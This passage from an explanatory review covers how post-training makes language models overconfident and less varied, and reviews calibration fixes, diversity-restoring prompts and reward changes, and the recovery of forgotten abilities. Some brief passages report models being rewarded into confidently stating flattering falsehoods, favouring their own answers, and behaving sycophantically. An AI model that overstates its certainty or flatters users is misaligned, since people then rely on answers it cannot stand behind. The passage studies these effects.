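Newer open models mostly show a larger increase than GPT-4 did. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their tuned versions on MMLU. They gave each tuned model the questions both as plain text and in the chat format, which marks what the user wrote and what the assistant wrote.

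| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned (chat) | ECE, base | ECE, tuned (plain text) | ECE, tuned (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

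Accuracy rose by about 5 points on average, and the expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.16. Most of the increase in ECE appeared even without the chat format, so the training itself caused most of it. In all three model families, calibration worsened more in the smaller model. These ECE values cover the probabilities of all four options, whereas Kadavath and colleagues used only the probability of the most likely option, so the two studies' errors aren't directly comparable.

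Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues blame instruction tuning, but they use the term for everything between the base model and the finished assistant, including preference tuning. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) examined the stages separately in older models and found that instruction tuning significantly damaged calibration, while RLHF afterwards had little further effect. Laubrock's results on German texts and Thede's on legal and medical training also suggested that instruction tuning was the more harmful stage.

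Commercial models can also have extremely high confidence. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini had a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. Raw confidence can't be used to tell which answers within such a group are more likely to be wrong.

In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) had models, including frontier models from 2026, predict the output of tiny hidden programs. They could calculate the ideal probabilities under a stated set of assumptions. Models got up to 92% of the answers right, but in 45 of the 46 setups that revealed their probabilities, those probabilities were further from the ideal than random typing would have been. The models didn't know the assumptions, and Ozelim and Zenil avoid calling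 this calibration. Still, the results show that a model can choose the right answer while spreading the rest of its probability badly.

### Why tuning makes models overconfident

In the earlier example, tuning raised confidence in an answer from 60% to 92% without any new evidence. If such answers are right 60% of the time, their calibration error rises from 0 to 0.32. Tuning can cause this overconfidence with checkable rewards as well as human preferences. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), three small models became most overconfident when the reward depended only on correctness.

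Reward models also favour answers that express confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang et al., 2024) took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and added a confidence score to the end of each answer. Between two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with a random score from 7 to 10 over the copy with a score from 0 to 3, even when the answer was the worse one of its pair. When the better answer had the low score and the worse answer had the high one, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they had without scores.

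Their comparison of models before and after preference tuning fits this. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, models with only instruction tuning stated a wide range of confidence scores. After RLHF or DPO, nearly all the scores were at the high end.

Hedging can lower an answer's reward even when nobody asks for a confidence score. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports the average scores that a public reward model gave to different phrasings: 4.0 for plain statements, 0.8 for emphatically confident ones and −1.9 for hedged ones. If two answers differed by the gap between plain and hedged wording, the Bradley-Terry model would predict a preference for the plain one more than 99% of the time. This reward model therefore strongly discouraged doubt, though it didn't simply favour the most confident wording. InstructGPT's excessive hedging suggests that developers have some control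 over whether training discourages doubt.

RLHF's effect on measured calibration is less clear than the reward models' bias. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but some of their results show the opposite. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3 8B's ECE fell from 0.21 to 0.17 after RLHF, while its accuracy rose from 72% to 76%. If a model always reports near-certainty, its ECE is close to its error rate, so higher accuracy alone lowers its ECE. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes the same effect after reinforcement learning on a Qwen model.

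Developers have little incentive to correct overconfidence, because most benchmarks score only accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that "I don't know" usually earns zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

### When repeated answers all agree

Agreement among a model's repeated answers is a popular check on its confidence because it doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. If ten answers to the same question differ, the model is probably guessing. The check fails when a tuned model gives the same answer every time, whether the answer is right or wrong.

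*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how often this happens. A tuned Qwen3 14B answered each of TruthfulQA's 790 questions ten times, and a program grouped similar answers together. All ten answers fell into one group on 40% of the questions when the program compared their spelling, and on 79% when it compared their meaning. Liu also used the spelling method, which is stricter, to compare the tuned model with its base model on 200 questions. The tuned model's answers formed a single group on 28.5% of the questions, and the base model's on 1%.

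Part of this comes from short answers. Liu's main results come from answers limited to 40 tokens. On a set of 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens reduced the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group from 32% to 8%. The paper's abstract gives 33.5% for the 200-token limit on a set of 200 questions, so it isn't clear how common the problem is in longer answers.

Liu attributes the problem to DPO, but the evidence for this is thin. In the Zephyr 7B family, the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group was 0% in the base model, 1.5% after instruction tuning and 4% after DPO. With 200 questions, the increase after DPO is only from three questions to eight. The average number of different answers fell by about the same amount at each stage, from 9.3 to 8.6 to 8.0. In Tülu 3, it fell from 9.5 to 9.0 after instruction tuning, then rose to 9.3 after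 the combined DPO and RLVR stages. The largest effect was in Qwen3, but its developers haven't released a version from between the two stages, so the effect can't be traced to either one.

When all ten answers agree, a measure based on their differences can't distinguish right from wrong, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. On these questions, token entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities are as it writes, reached 0.60, which is still too weak to rely on. Across all 790 questions, token entropy scored 0.60 and the best sampling method scored 0.59, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

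Token entropy worked better on primary-school mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.72. Keeping only the half of the answers with the lowest entropy raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. But keeping the shortest answers raised it to 96.0%, probably because the model writes more when a problem is hard.

The base model's variety wouldn't necessarily have made agreement among its answers a better guide to correctness. It gave more than nine different answers in ten tries on average, so its answers must have differed on many questions it could answer, as well as on those it couldn't.

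### Adjusting the probabilities

The simplest fix is temperature scaling, which adjusts the temperature, T, used to calculate the model's probabilities. A T above 1 makes the model less confident. With two possible answers, a T of 2.5 turns 99% into about 86% and 90% into about 71%. Kadavath and colleagues found that a T of 2.5 largely fixed their RLHF model's calibration on three tests.

Temperature scaling doesn't change which answer is most likely, so it doesn't affect accuracy if the model always gives that answer, and it can't correct a wrong answer that tuning has put first. It can reverse tuning exactly only if the reward for each answer equals a constant c times the logarithm of the answer's old probability. The tuning formula then raises every old probability to the power 1 + c/β, and a temperature of 1 + c/β restores them. A reward for agreeing with the user doesn't follow the old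 probabilities like this, so no single temperature will undo it. Kadavath and colleagues warn that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration beyond what temperature can fix.

More flexible recalibration methods can do better. The method in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) predicts a separate temperature for each token. The paper reports that this improved calibration by 10 to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks, without losing the gains from RLHF. The method in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* brought the average ECE on test questions below 0.05 for most benchmarks, though it was 0.074 on medical exam questions.

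Neither method changes how sure a model sounds. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, models preferred confident phrases to hedges even at the highest temperatures.

### Asking the model how sure it is

For a tuned model, stated confidence can be more accurate than token probability. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated confidence was substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after temperature scaling. Stated confidence is useful for people who can't see a commercial model's probabilities, and it doesn't require retraining.

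The 2026 results are much less encouraging. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, the average ECE was 0.39 for base models and 0.61 for tuned ones, compared with 0.22 for the tuned models' token probabilities. Some of this error comes from asking about each of the four options separately, including the three wrong ones, so a model that always said 100% would have an ECE of 0.75. Token probabilities for the four options must add up to 100%, but separately stated percentages don't have to, and the models' totals were often two or three times that.

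The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. When the researchers put the same answer in the assistant's part of the conversation instead of the user's, the models stated 18 points more confidence on average. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues contrast this with sycophancy, which would lead a model to favour the user's answer. The result is compatible with sycophancy, because the user in these prompts supplied an answer without arguing for it.

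A developer can use this bias to improve calibration by copying the model's answer into a new user message and then asking how likely it is to be correct. Compared with asking the model about its own answer, this lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated percentages by 0.18 on MMLU, 0.08 on primary-school mathematics and 0.06 on TruthfulQA. Accuracy stays the same because the answer doesn't change. On GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, the ECE on MMLU fell by 0.09. GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may have a smaller or larger bias.

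### Training models to be calibrated

Leng and colleagues corrected the reward in two ways. In one, they trained the reward model to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. Compared with an uncorrected reward model, this lowered Llama 3 8B's ECE on primary-school mathematics by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

The other kept the reward model but changed how it scored confidence:

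new reward = answer's reward + 2 × (answer's reward − recent average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

Here the reward model scores the answer without its confidence statement. If the recent average is 2, an answer with a reward of 3 gets 3.8 when the stated confidence is 90% and 2.2 when it is 10%. An answer with a reward of 1 gets 0.2 at 90% confidence and 1.8 at 10%. Neither method needs an answer key, which keeps costs low. But both tie confidence to the reward model's scores, so if a flattering falsehood scores well, the model being trained learns to state it confidently. AUROC also stayed below 0.7 throughout the main results, so the models' stated confidence remained a poor guide to which answers were right.

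Further training after preference tuning can help too. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) started with a Llama 3.1 8B model that DPO had made overconfident, and improved its calibration with further fine-tuning. As fine-tuning continued to improve performance, however, models entered a "non-calibratable regime", in which keeping the calibration error low required an extra penalty in the training objective.

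In *Know When You're Wrong*, supervised training on correct answers brought a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already gone through reinforcement learning to an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.88. For the mathematics and trivia examples, the researchers had the model write its own reasoning and kept only the correct attempts, which they considered critical for preserving its performance. Earlier work had found that supervised instruction tuning damages calibration, so the choice of training text probably matters more than the method. The model was tested on the same seven tasks it was trained on, so it is unclear how well the repair works on other tasks.

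A more direct solution is to reward calibration along with correctness, as Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025. One way is to give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtract the squared difference between that score and the model's stated confidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, claiming 100% confidence earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, while claiming 60% earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, the highest possible average. The model still gains from being right more often, because its best possible average reward is the square of its chance of being right.

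The squared penalty is called the Brier score. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters became well calibrated on mathematics problems when trained with Brier-type rewards. These rewards also led to less overconfidence than rewarding correctness alone on other datasets and in two other small models.

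These rewards work less well if the model starts out giving the same confidence for nearly every answer. If it almost always outputs 95%, training has few chances to reward it for outputting 60%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, which teaches the model a wider range of confidence levels based on its own repeated attempts. The paper reports better calibration and better separation of right from wrong answers across 16 benchmarks.

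Calibration learned on one kind of question doesn't always transfer to others. Kadavath and colleagues trained their largest model on trivia to predict whether it could answer a question correctly. Its predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.86. When the task was to supply the missing last word of a passage, the AUROC was 0.61 and the model greatly underestimated its ability. Training on four kinds of task fixed that underestimate, but on mathematics word problems, which weren't among the four, the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

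## Variety and originality of answers

The sharpening that makes tuned models overconfident also makes their answers more alike. This does little harm when a question has one right answer that the model already tends to give. But someone who asks for ten slogans, or gives a model a hundred tries at a hard problem, needs the answers to differ. Tuned models usually give less varied answers than their base models, though studies that describe this as a loss of creativity often measure quite different things.

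### Four meanings of creativity

In these studies, creativity can mean how much one model's answers to the same request vary, how much answers differ between models, how novel a single answer is, or how good people think it is.

Variety within a model, variety between models, and novelty are separate properties. Suppose two models write metaphors for time. If one always answers "a river" and the other always answers "a thief", neither model's answers vary, but the two models always differ. If both choose at random from the same ten metaphors, each model's answers vary a lot, but switching models gives a user no new metaphors. A model that always gave the same unusual metaphor would score well for novelty and zero for variety.

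The most original writing also isn't always the most popular. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared poems by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and two tuned versions of it, Meta's own and Tülu 3. Each model wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics: coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. People judged the poems in pairs, separately for originality, pleasantness and overall preference.

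The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics but never the most pleasant one, and it won on preference only once. Across the poems, preference was correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). Training a model on choices like these would therefore reward pleasantness but not originality. However, there were only four topics, and each winner was only the best of 15 poems, so the wins are weak evidence about the base model's average poem.

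Novelty is also hard to score automatically. A program can calculate how improbable a text is, but as Hua and Raley argue in *Optimization Is Not All You Need* (2026), it can't determine whether the text is improbable because it is inventive or because it is wrong. A base model that goes off topic may therefore look more creative than it is.

### Random numbers and games

In a 2024 paper usually cited for the loss of variety, Robert Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with supervised training on example answers. They found that RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar inputs but gave less varied answers.

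West and Potts asked the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models, and four tuned versions of each, for a random whole number from 0 to 10, and collected 1,500 answers per model. The base models came fairly close to choosing all eleven numbers equally often. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, and Meta's version gave it most of the time. Since 7 was also the base models' most common answer, tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing bias, which people also have.

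When West and Potts asked for ten numbers in one answer, three of the four large tuned models used the numbers more evenly than the base model did. But the tuned models repeated numbers less often than random selection would. Ten random numbers from this range usually include about three repeats, and only about one set in 650 has none. Every tuned model most often gave a set with no repeats.

Predictability is a weakness in games where an opponent can exploit it. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that could read their probabilities and always countered their most likely move. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models.

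| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | +71 |
| Base model | −15 | +51 |
| Tülu 3, instruction tuning only | −21 | +6 |
| Tülu 3, after DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Tülu 3, after all stages | −34 | −34 |
| Meta's tuned version | −50 | −38 |

Instruction tuning lowered performance in hide-and-seek by 45 points, and DPO lowered it by another 36. In rock-paper-scissors, instruction tuning lowered performance by 6 points and DPO by 13. The final reinforcement learning stage changed little. Tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

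The opponent had an unrealistic advantage because it knew the model's probabilities, which a real opponent would have to guess from past moves. A model with access to software tools could also run a random number generator. But a tuned model that negotiates for someone may not detect that it has become predictable.

### Predicting what people will do

Tuning can also make a model worse at predicting people, who don't always behave in ways a rater would approve of. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* compared 120 base models with their tuned versions on 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. The players bargained over money, negotiated prices, decided whether to trust a seller, or played one of two classic games of cooperation and coordination.

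For each decision, the researchers read the probability that a model gave to each option, such as accepting or rejecting an offer, and correlated these probabilities with what people did. The base model had the higher correlation in 213 of 235 usable comparisons. It still had the higher correlation at least five times as often as the tuned model when both received the same plain prompt, and when both received the chat format that only the tuned model had trained on.

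Tuned models did better when there was no history between the players. They won 57 of 71 comparisons on games that people played only once, and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. Even in the longer games, they led in the first round. In bargaining, for example, they won 61 comparisons to 32 in round one, but lost 82 to 4 from the second round onward.

The researchers think this happens because tuning shifts a model towards how people ought to behave. That helps with simple one-off choices, where people tend to act as textbook theory recommends, but not in longer games, where people bluff, retaliate and respond to how the other side has treated them. General forgetting is a poor explanation, because it should have made the tuned models worse at the one-off choices too. A constant bias doesn't affect correlation, so the tuned models didn't score lower merely by slightly overpredicting everyone's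 cooperation.

These counts of wins don't measure how large each difference was. Many of the models are also closely related, and Qwen models account for 97 of the 235 comparisons. The people in the long games were playing against AI systems, usually without knowing it, so they may have behaved differently than they would with another person.

### Similarity between models

Asking several models adds little variety if they all give similar answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with GPT-4. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers per request from each. They compared the answers using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Two texts with identical embeddings have a similarity of 1.

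The average similarity among one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers was nearly as high, from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these numbers exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that. When Schaeffer and colleagues sorted answers to the same request by their main idea, pairs with different ideas still had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original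 study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so they were still more alike than expected, but by much less than the first comparison suggests.

They also re-examined the original study's best-known example, in which metaphors about time seemed to form two groups, rivers and weavers. Of the answers from 43 of the original models, 90% used a river and 3% used weaving. Of the answers from 15 newer models, 81% used a river. The remaining answers contained many rarer metaphors, and a prompt can bring out an idea that a model already produces occasionally.

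Neither study includes human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models may make the comparison because people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that most submissions came from AI, and left them out.

This evidence doesn't show that preference tuning causes the similarity. Jiang and colleagues do not identify the cause, but mention shared training data, text written by other models, and alignment as possibilities.

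### Raters' liking for the familiar

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the loss of variety to "typicality bias". Psychologists have found that people tend to judge text more favourably when it is familiar and easy to process. If raters do the same, they will choose the more predictable of two equally good answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. The two answers in each pair had the same rating for correctness, but raters tended to find the one that a base model considered more likely more helpful. The researchers describe the reward as

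reward = true quality + α × log(probability under the base model)

where α (alpha) measures the liking for typical text. They estimated it at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. For answers of equal quality, tuning then raises every old probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales the results to sum to 1.

A slight preference for the familiar can remove nearly all the variety in a model's answers. Suppose a model chooses among three equally good metaphors, picking a river 60% of the time, a thief 30% and a weaver 10%. If α and β are both 0.5, the exponent is 2, and the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. If β is 0.1 instead, the exponent is 6, and the river's share rises to 98.5%.

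The estimates of α can't be used directly in this example, because Zhang and colleagues used the likelihood per token, while the formula uses the likelihood of the whole answer. For a 50-token answer, the same bias would add only a fiftieth as much to the exponent. Some of the apparent typicality bias may also be a preference for clear writing, since the clearer of two equally correct answers is probably more predictable.

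### An objective that favours few answers

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) attribute mode collapse, in which a model settles on a few of many good answers, to the training objective. They argue that the objective's best solution often has little variety, so mode collapse can occur even without a faulty algorithm or biased raters.

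One reason is that a weak penalty magnifies small differences in reward. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a low β. At that setting, if two answers start out equally likely, the one with a reward 0.01 higher ends up about 22,000 times as likely as the other.

Reward models may score answers differently even when people have no clear preference between them. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, and found that reward models' scores matched the ratings less well among answers that people considered about equally good. Part of that decline is automatic, since there is less difference to predict, but a weakly penalised model would still be trained towards whichever answer the reward model happened to score higher.

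Rewarding all correct methods equally doesn't restore variety either. Suppose a model solves a problem by one correct method 30% of the time, by another 3% of the time, and otherwise fails. A reward for correct answers can remove the failures, but the common method remains ten times as likely as the rare one, so the shares become about 91% and 9%. Reducing β doesn't change that ratio.

According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the imbalance can grow even without the penalty, which only works against collapse. The more often the model uses a method during training, the more reinforcement that method receives.

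### What would tell the explanations apart

Both explanations use the same formula, so they may both be right. Raters could slightly favor typical answers, and a weak penalty would then magnify that preference.

To separate the effect of typicality bias from that of the training objective, researchers could train one copy of a model on ordinary preference data and another on pairs in which the preferred and rejected answers are equally predictable. If the second copy keeps much more of its variety, typicality bias is an important cause. If both lose about the same amount, the objective is enough to cause the loss. Researchers could also check which answers survive, because typicality bias favours the base model's most common answers, while a weak penalty favours whichever answers score highest, even if the base model rarely produced them.

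Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that tuned models' answers stayed similar even at high temperatures. If typicality bias were the whole cause, raising the temperature should restore most of the variety. The finding is therefore evidence against typicality bias as a complete explanation, but it isn't decisive, because the formula applies to whole answers while temperature acts on each token.

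Neither explanation accounts for the loss of variety during instruction tuning, because that stage uses neither raters' choices nor a reward. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems by 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models, scoring it as 100% minus the poems' average similarity. The score fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after DPO. Each stage roughly halved the score, but instruction tuning accounted for 71% of the total percentage-point drop. Some of the base model's higher score may come from poems that drifted off the subject.

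The choice of examples in post-training probably matters. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compared two lines of Olmo 3 trained with the same sequence of methods but different data, and found that they lost different amounts of variety. *PRISM* (2026) notes that training on a single solution per problem leaves out many valid ones. Yun and colleagues found that the markers used in the chat format also significantly restrict what a model writes.

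### Asking for several answers with probabilities

The simplest remedy is a different prompt. In verbalized sampling, a user asks, for example, for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of one joke. Zhang and colleagues reason that a model that has collapsed onto its most typical answer will give its most typical joke when asked for one, but should give a typical set when asked for several with probabilities. That set should resemble the spread of jokes in the model's pretraining data.

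On poems, stories and jokes, this raised an automatic measure of variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The DPO-trained Tülu 3 model recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. People also noticed the difference. The table shows their ratings of pairs of texts, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
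| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list accounts for nearly all of the improvement in jokes. For poems and stories, the probabilities made more difference.

Asking for a plain list can also work better than verbalized sampling. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid answers to simple questions within 100 tries when the prompt asked for all of them, but 78% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. That prompt puts the request in the system message, which normally contains a developer's instructions. With a plain request in the system message, GPT-4o covered 76%, so the position of the request mattered more than whether it asked for probabilities.

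The loss in quality seems small but depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet grade the texts. Asking for several texts at once lowered the grades somewhat, especially for smaller models. Two versions of this request, one with step-by-step thinking and one spread over several turns, improved the grades of larger models. On questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state, nearly all the answers remained correct.

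### Other prompts and sampling settings

Telling a model to avoid the obvious helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, including one that cast the model as a poet known for startling images. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers a grader could classify. However, the estimated number of different ideas didn't increase significantly, and the share of unclassifiable answers rose from 20% to around 40%. The researchers didn't measure quality, so some of the extra variety may be confusion.

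Changing the sampling settings needs no new prompt, but it has clearer limits. Too high a temperature makes the text incoherent. Min-p sampling is meant to prevent this by excluding words that are much less likely than the model's first choice. Jiang and colleagues used it at a temperature of 2, and 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that changes to training are also needed. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that min-p may never have increased variety, because they see no advantage over ordinary sampling in the human ratings its developers collected.

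Temperature settings and prompts can work together. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, and verbalized sampling gave a better balance of variety and quality than ordinary prompts did.

### Rewarding variety during training

Developers can also change the reward. The method that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), gives a bonus to good answers that the starting model rarely produces. To make a rare answer as likely as a common one with the same reward, the bonus has to be

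bonus = β × log(common answer's old probability ÷ rare answer's old probability)

For the two correct methods, with probabilities of 30% and 3% before training and β at 0.1, the bonus is 0.23. After training with the bonus, each method would have about half of the probability, whereas without it they would have 91% and 9%. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

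*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each answer's reward by the model's current probability of giving that answer. At the training optimum, the model then gives answers in proportion to their rewards. If two answers have rewards of 3 and 1, the model gives them 75% and 25% of the time. This preserves more variety, but the model also gives a mediocre answer often, which would be a poor result for someone who asks only once.

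Both methods depend on accurate rewards. If a reward model gives a high score to a rare but false answer, MARA will make that answer as common as the true one. The risk is lower in mathematics or programming, where a program can check the result.

### When many attempts help

When a model gets many attempts at a problem, narrower output can lower its chance of solving it at least once (pass@k), even if its success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) doesn't fall. Researchers have seen this pattern mainly after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. *SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) reports that this training reliably improves pass@1 but often brings no comparable gain in pass@k. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes frequent drops in pass@k and the loss of skills the model had before. *PRISM* attributes the limited benefit of extra attempts to models repeating the same solution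 patterns.

The tuning formula alone can't explain a fall in pass@k under checkable rewards. In the formula, correct answers gain probability only from wrong ones, so the chance of finding at least one correct answer should rise on every problem the model could already solve. A fall must have another cause. For example, a rare solution may never come up during training, or training on one problem may change weights the model needs for another.

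Preference tuning lacks this safeguard even in theory, because raters may prefer a wrong answer. But the falls in pass@k come from a different kind of training, so they aren't direct evidence that tuning for agreeableness harms problem solving. The pass@20 comparisons between base and tuned models are also inconclusive, because the two groups used different sampling methods.

Zhang and colleagues found indirect evidence that variety can help reasoning. They had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each of several prompts, then trained three small models on the questions and on solutions from another model. Before training, the small models' average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 32.8%. It fell to 30.6% after training on questions from an ordinary prompt, but rose to 34.3% with questions from plain lists and 37.5% with questions from the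 best version of verbalized sampling.

Variety is less useful when nobody can tell which attempt is right. A programmer can run a hundred versions of a program and keep one that passes the tests, but someone asking for advice on a dispute may choose the most flattering of five answers.

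## Whether the losses can be reversed

A better prompt can bring back several of the abilities that tuning seems to take away. Worked examples in the prompt restored most of InstructGPT's ability to answer questions that involve counting, and asking for several answers with their probabilities recovered much of the variety in a tuned model's poems. If no prompt works, restoring the ability requires changing the model's weights, and the size of the change depends on whether the ability is still present in the model.

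A developer who has saved the base model can restore every lost ability by going back to it, but this discards the tuning, so the model may again answer a question with more questions. OpenAI discarded less of the tuning when it withdrew the GPT-4o update, because the earlier version was also a tuned model. Repairing a model is harder than replacing it, because the developer has to restore the lost ability while keeping the model's ability to follow instructions and the other intended effects of tuning.

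### Telling suppressed abilities from erased ones

The easiest way to test whether a lost ability can be recovered is to change the prompt. If a new prompt restores the ability, it was only suppressed. Failure is weaker evidence that the ability is gone, because nobody can try every prompt. Results from prompts with worked examples need careful interpretation, since the examples may teach the model a method as well as show it what kind of answer to give.

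The next test is to retrain the model a little, but the retraining might teach the ability from scratch. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, avoided this problem by using invented facts. They trained a new model on the biographies of 100,000 fictitious people, then taught it to answer questions about them almost perfectly. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell to about 10% within 150 steps and later rose only to about 20%.

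To find out whether the old facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model once on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. The retraining contained none of the tested answers, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. The retrained model scored 96%. It still had the facts but had stopped using them to answer that kind of question, which Zheng and colleagues call spurious forgetting.

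The test is convincing for facts because knowing one person's birthday doesn't help anyone guess another's. Reasoning is different. A model that practises on one set of algebra problems may improve on another set because it has just learned algebra. To rule this out, researchers need to know how much training a model without the skill would need. They can then calculate what psychologists call savings:

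savings = 1 − (training needed to restore the skill ÷ training needed to teach it)

Suppose a skill took 2,000 examples to teach. If 100 examples restore it, the savings are 95% and most of the skill had survived. If restoring it takes 1,900, the savings are 5% and the skill had been almost entirely erased.

According to a simpler rule of thumb in *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025), spurious forgetting often reverses with 50 to 100 examples, while true forgetting takes extensive retraining on full datasets. But no fixed number of examples can suit every skill. In another of Zheng and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot that had stopped refusing harmful requests refused about 99% of them again after training on ten examples. Refusing may be easy to learn, so the quick recovery doesn't prove that the original safety training survived.

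### Removing the part that hides a fact

Researchers can also try to undo part of the change in the weights directly. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, after working out how new training can hide old facts. They first trained small networks on two groups of fictitious people, drawing each group's hometowns, employers and other details from separate lists. They then trained the networks on new people whose details came from only one group's lists. Recall of the other group collapsed, partly recovered as training continued, and then slowly declined. The partial recovery occurred even though the new training never repeated any of the old facts.

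Palit and colleagues explain this by splitting the change in the network's internal state for each old fact into two parts:

total change = shift common to all the old facts + drift specific to this fact

Suppose the network gives the correct hometown, Boston, a score of 5 and the best city from the new people's list a score of 3. Early in training, the network improves fastest by favouring every city on that list. If this common shift adds 4 to their scores, the wrong city outscores Boston 7 to 5, although the network's information about Boston is intact. Subtracting the 4 restores the right answer. But if specific drift has also lowered Boston's score to 2, subtracting the common shift still leaves the wrong city ahead, 3 to 2.

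The common shift caused the collapse, and the specific drift caused the slow decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from the network's scores, only the decline remained. The shift also partly reversed by itself during training. Networks of this kind rescale their internal states to a fixed size, so a large common shift leaves less room for the details that distinguish one fact from another. Once the network had learned the new people individually, the shift hindered it, so training reduced the shift.

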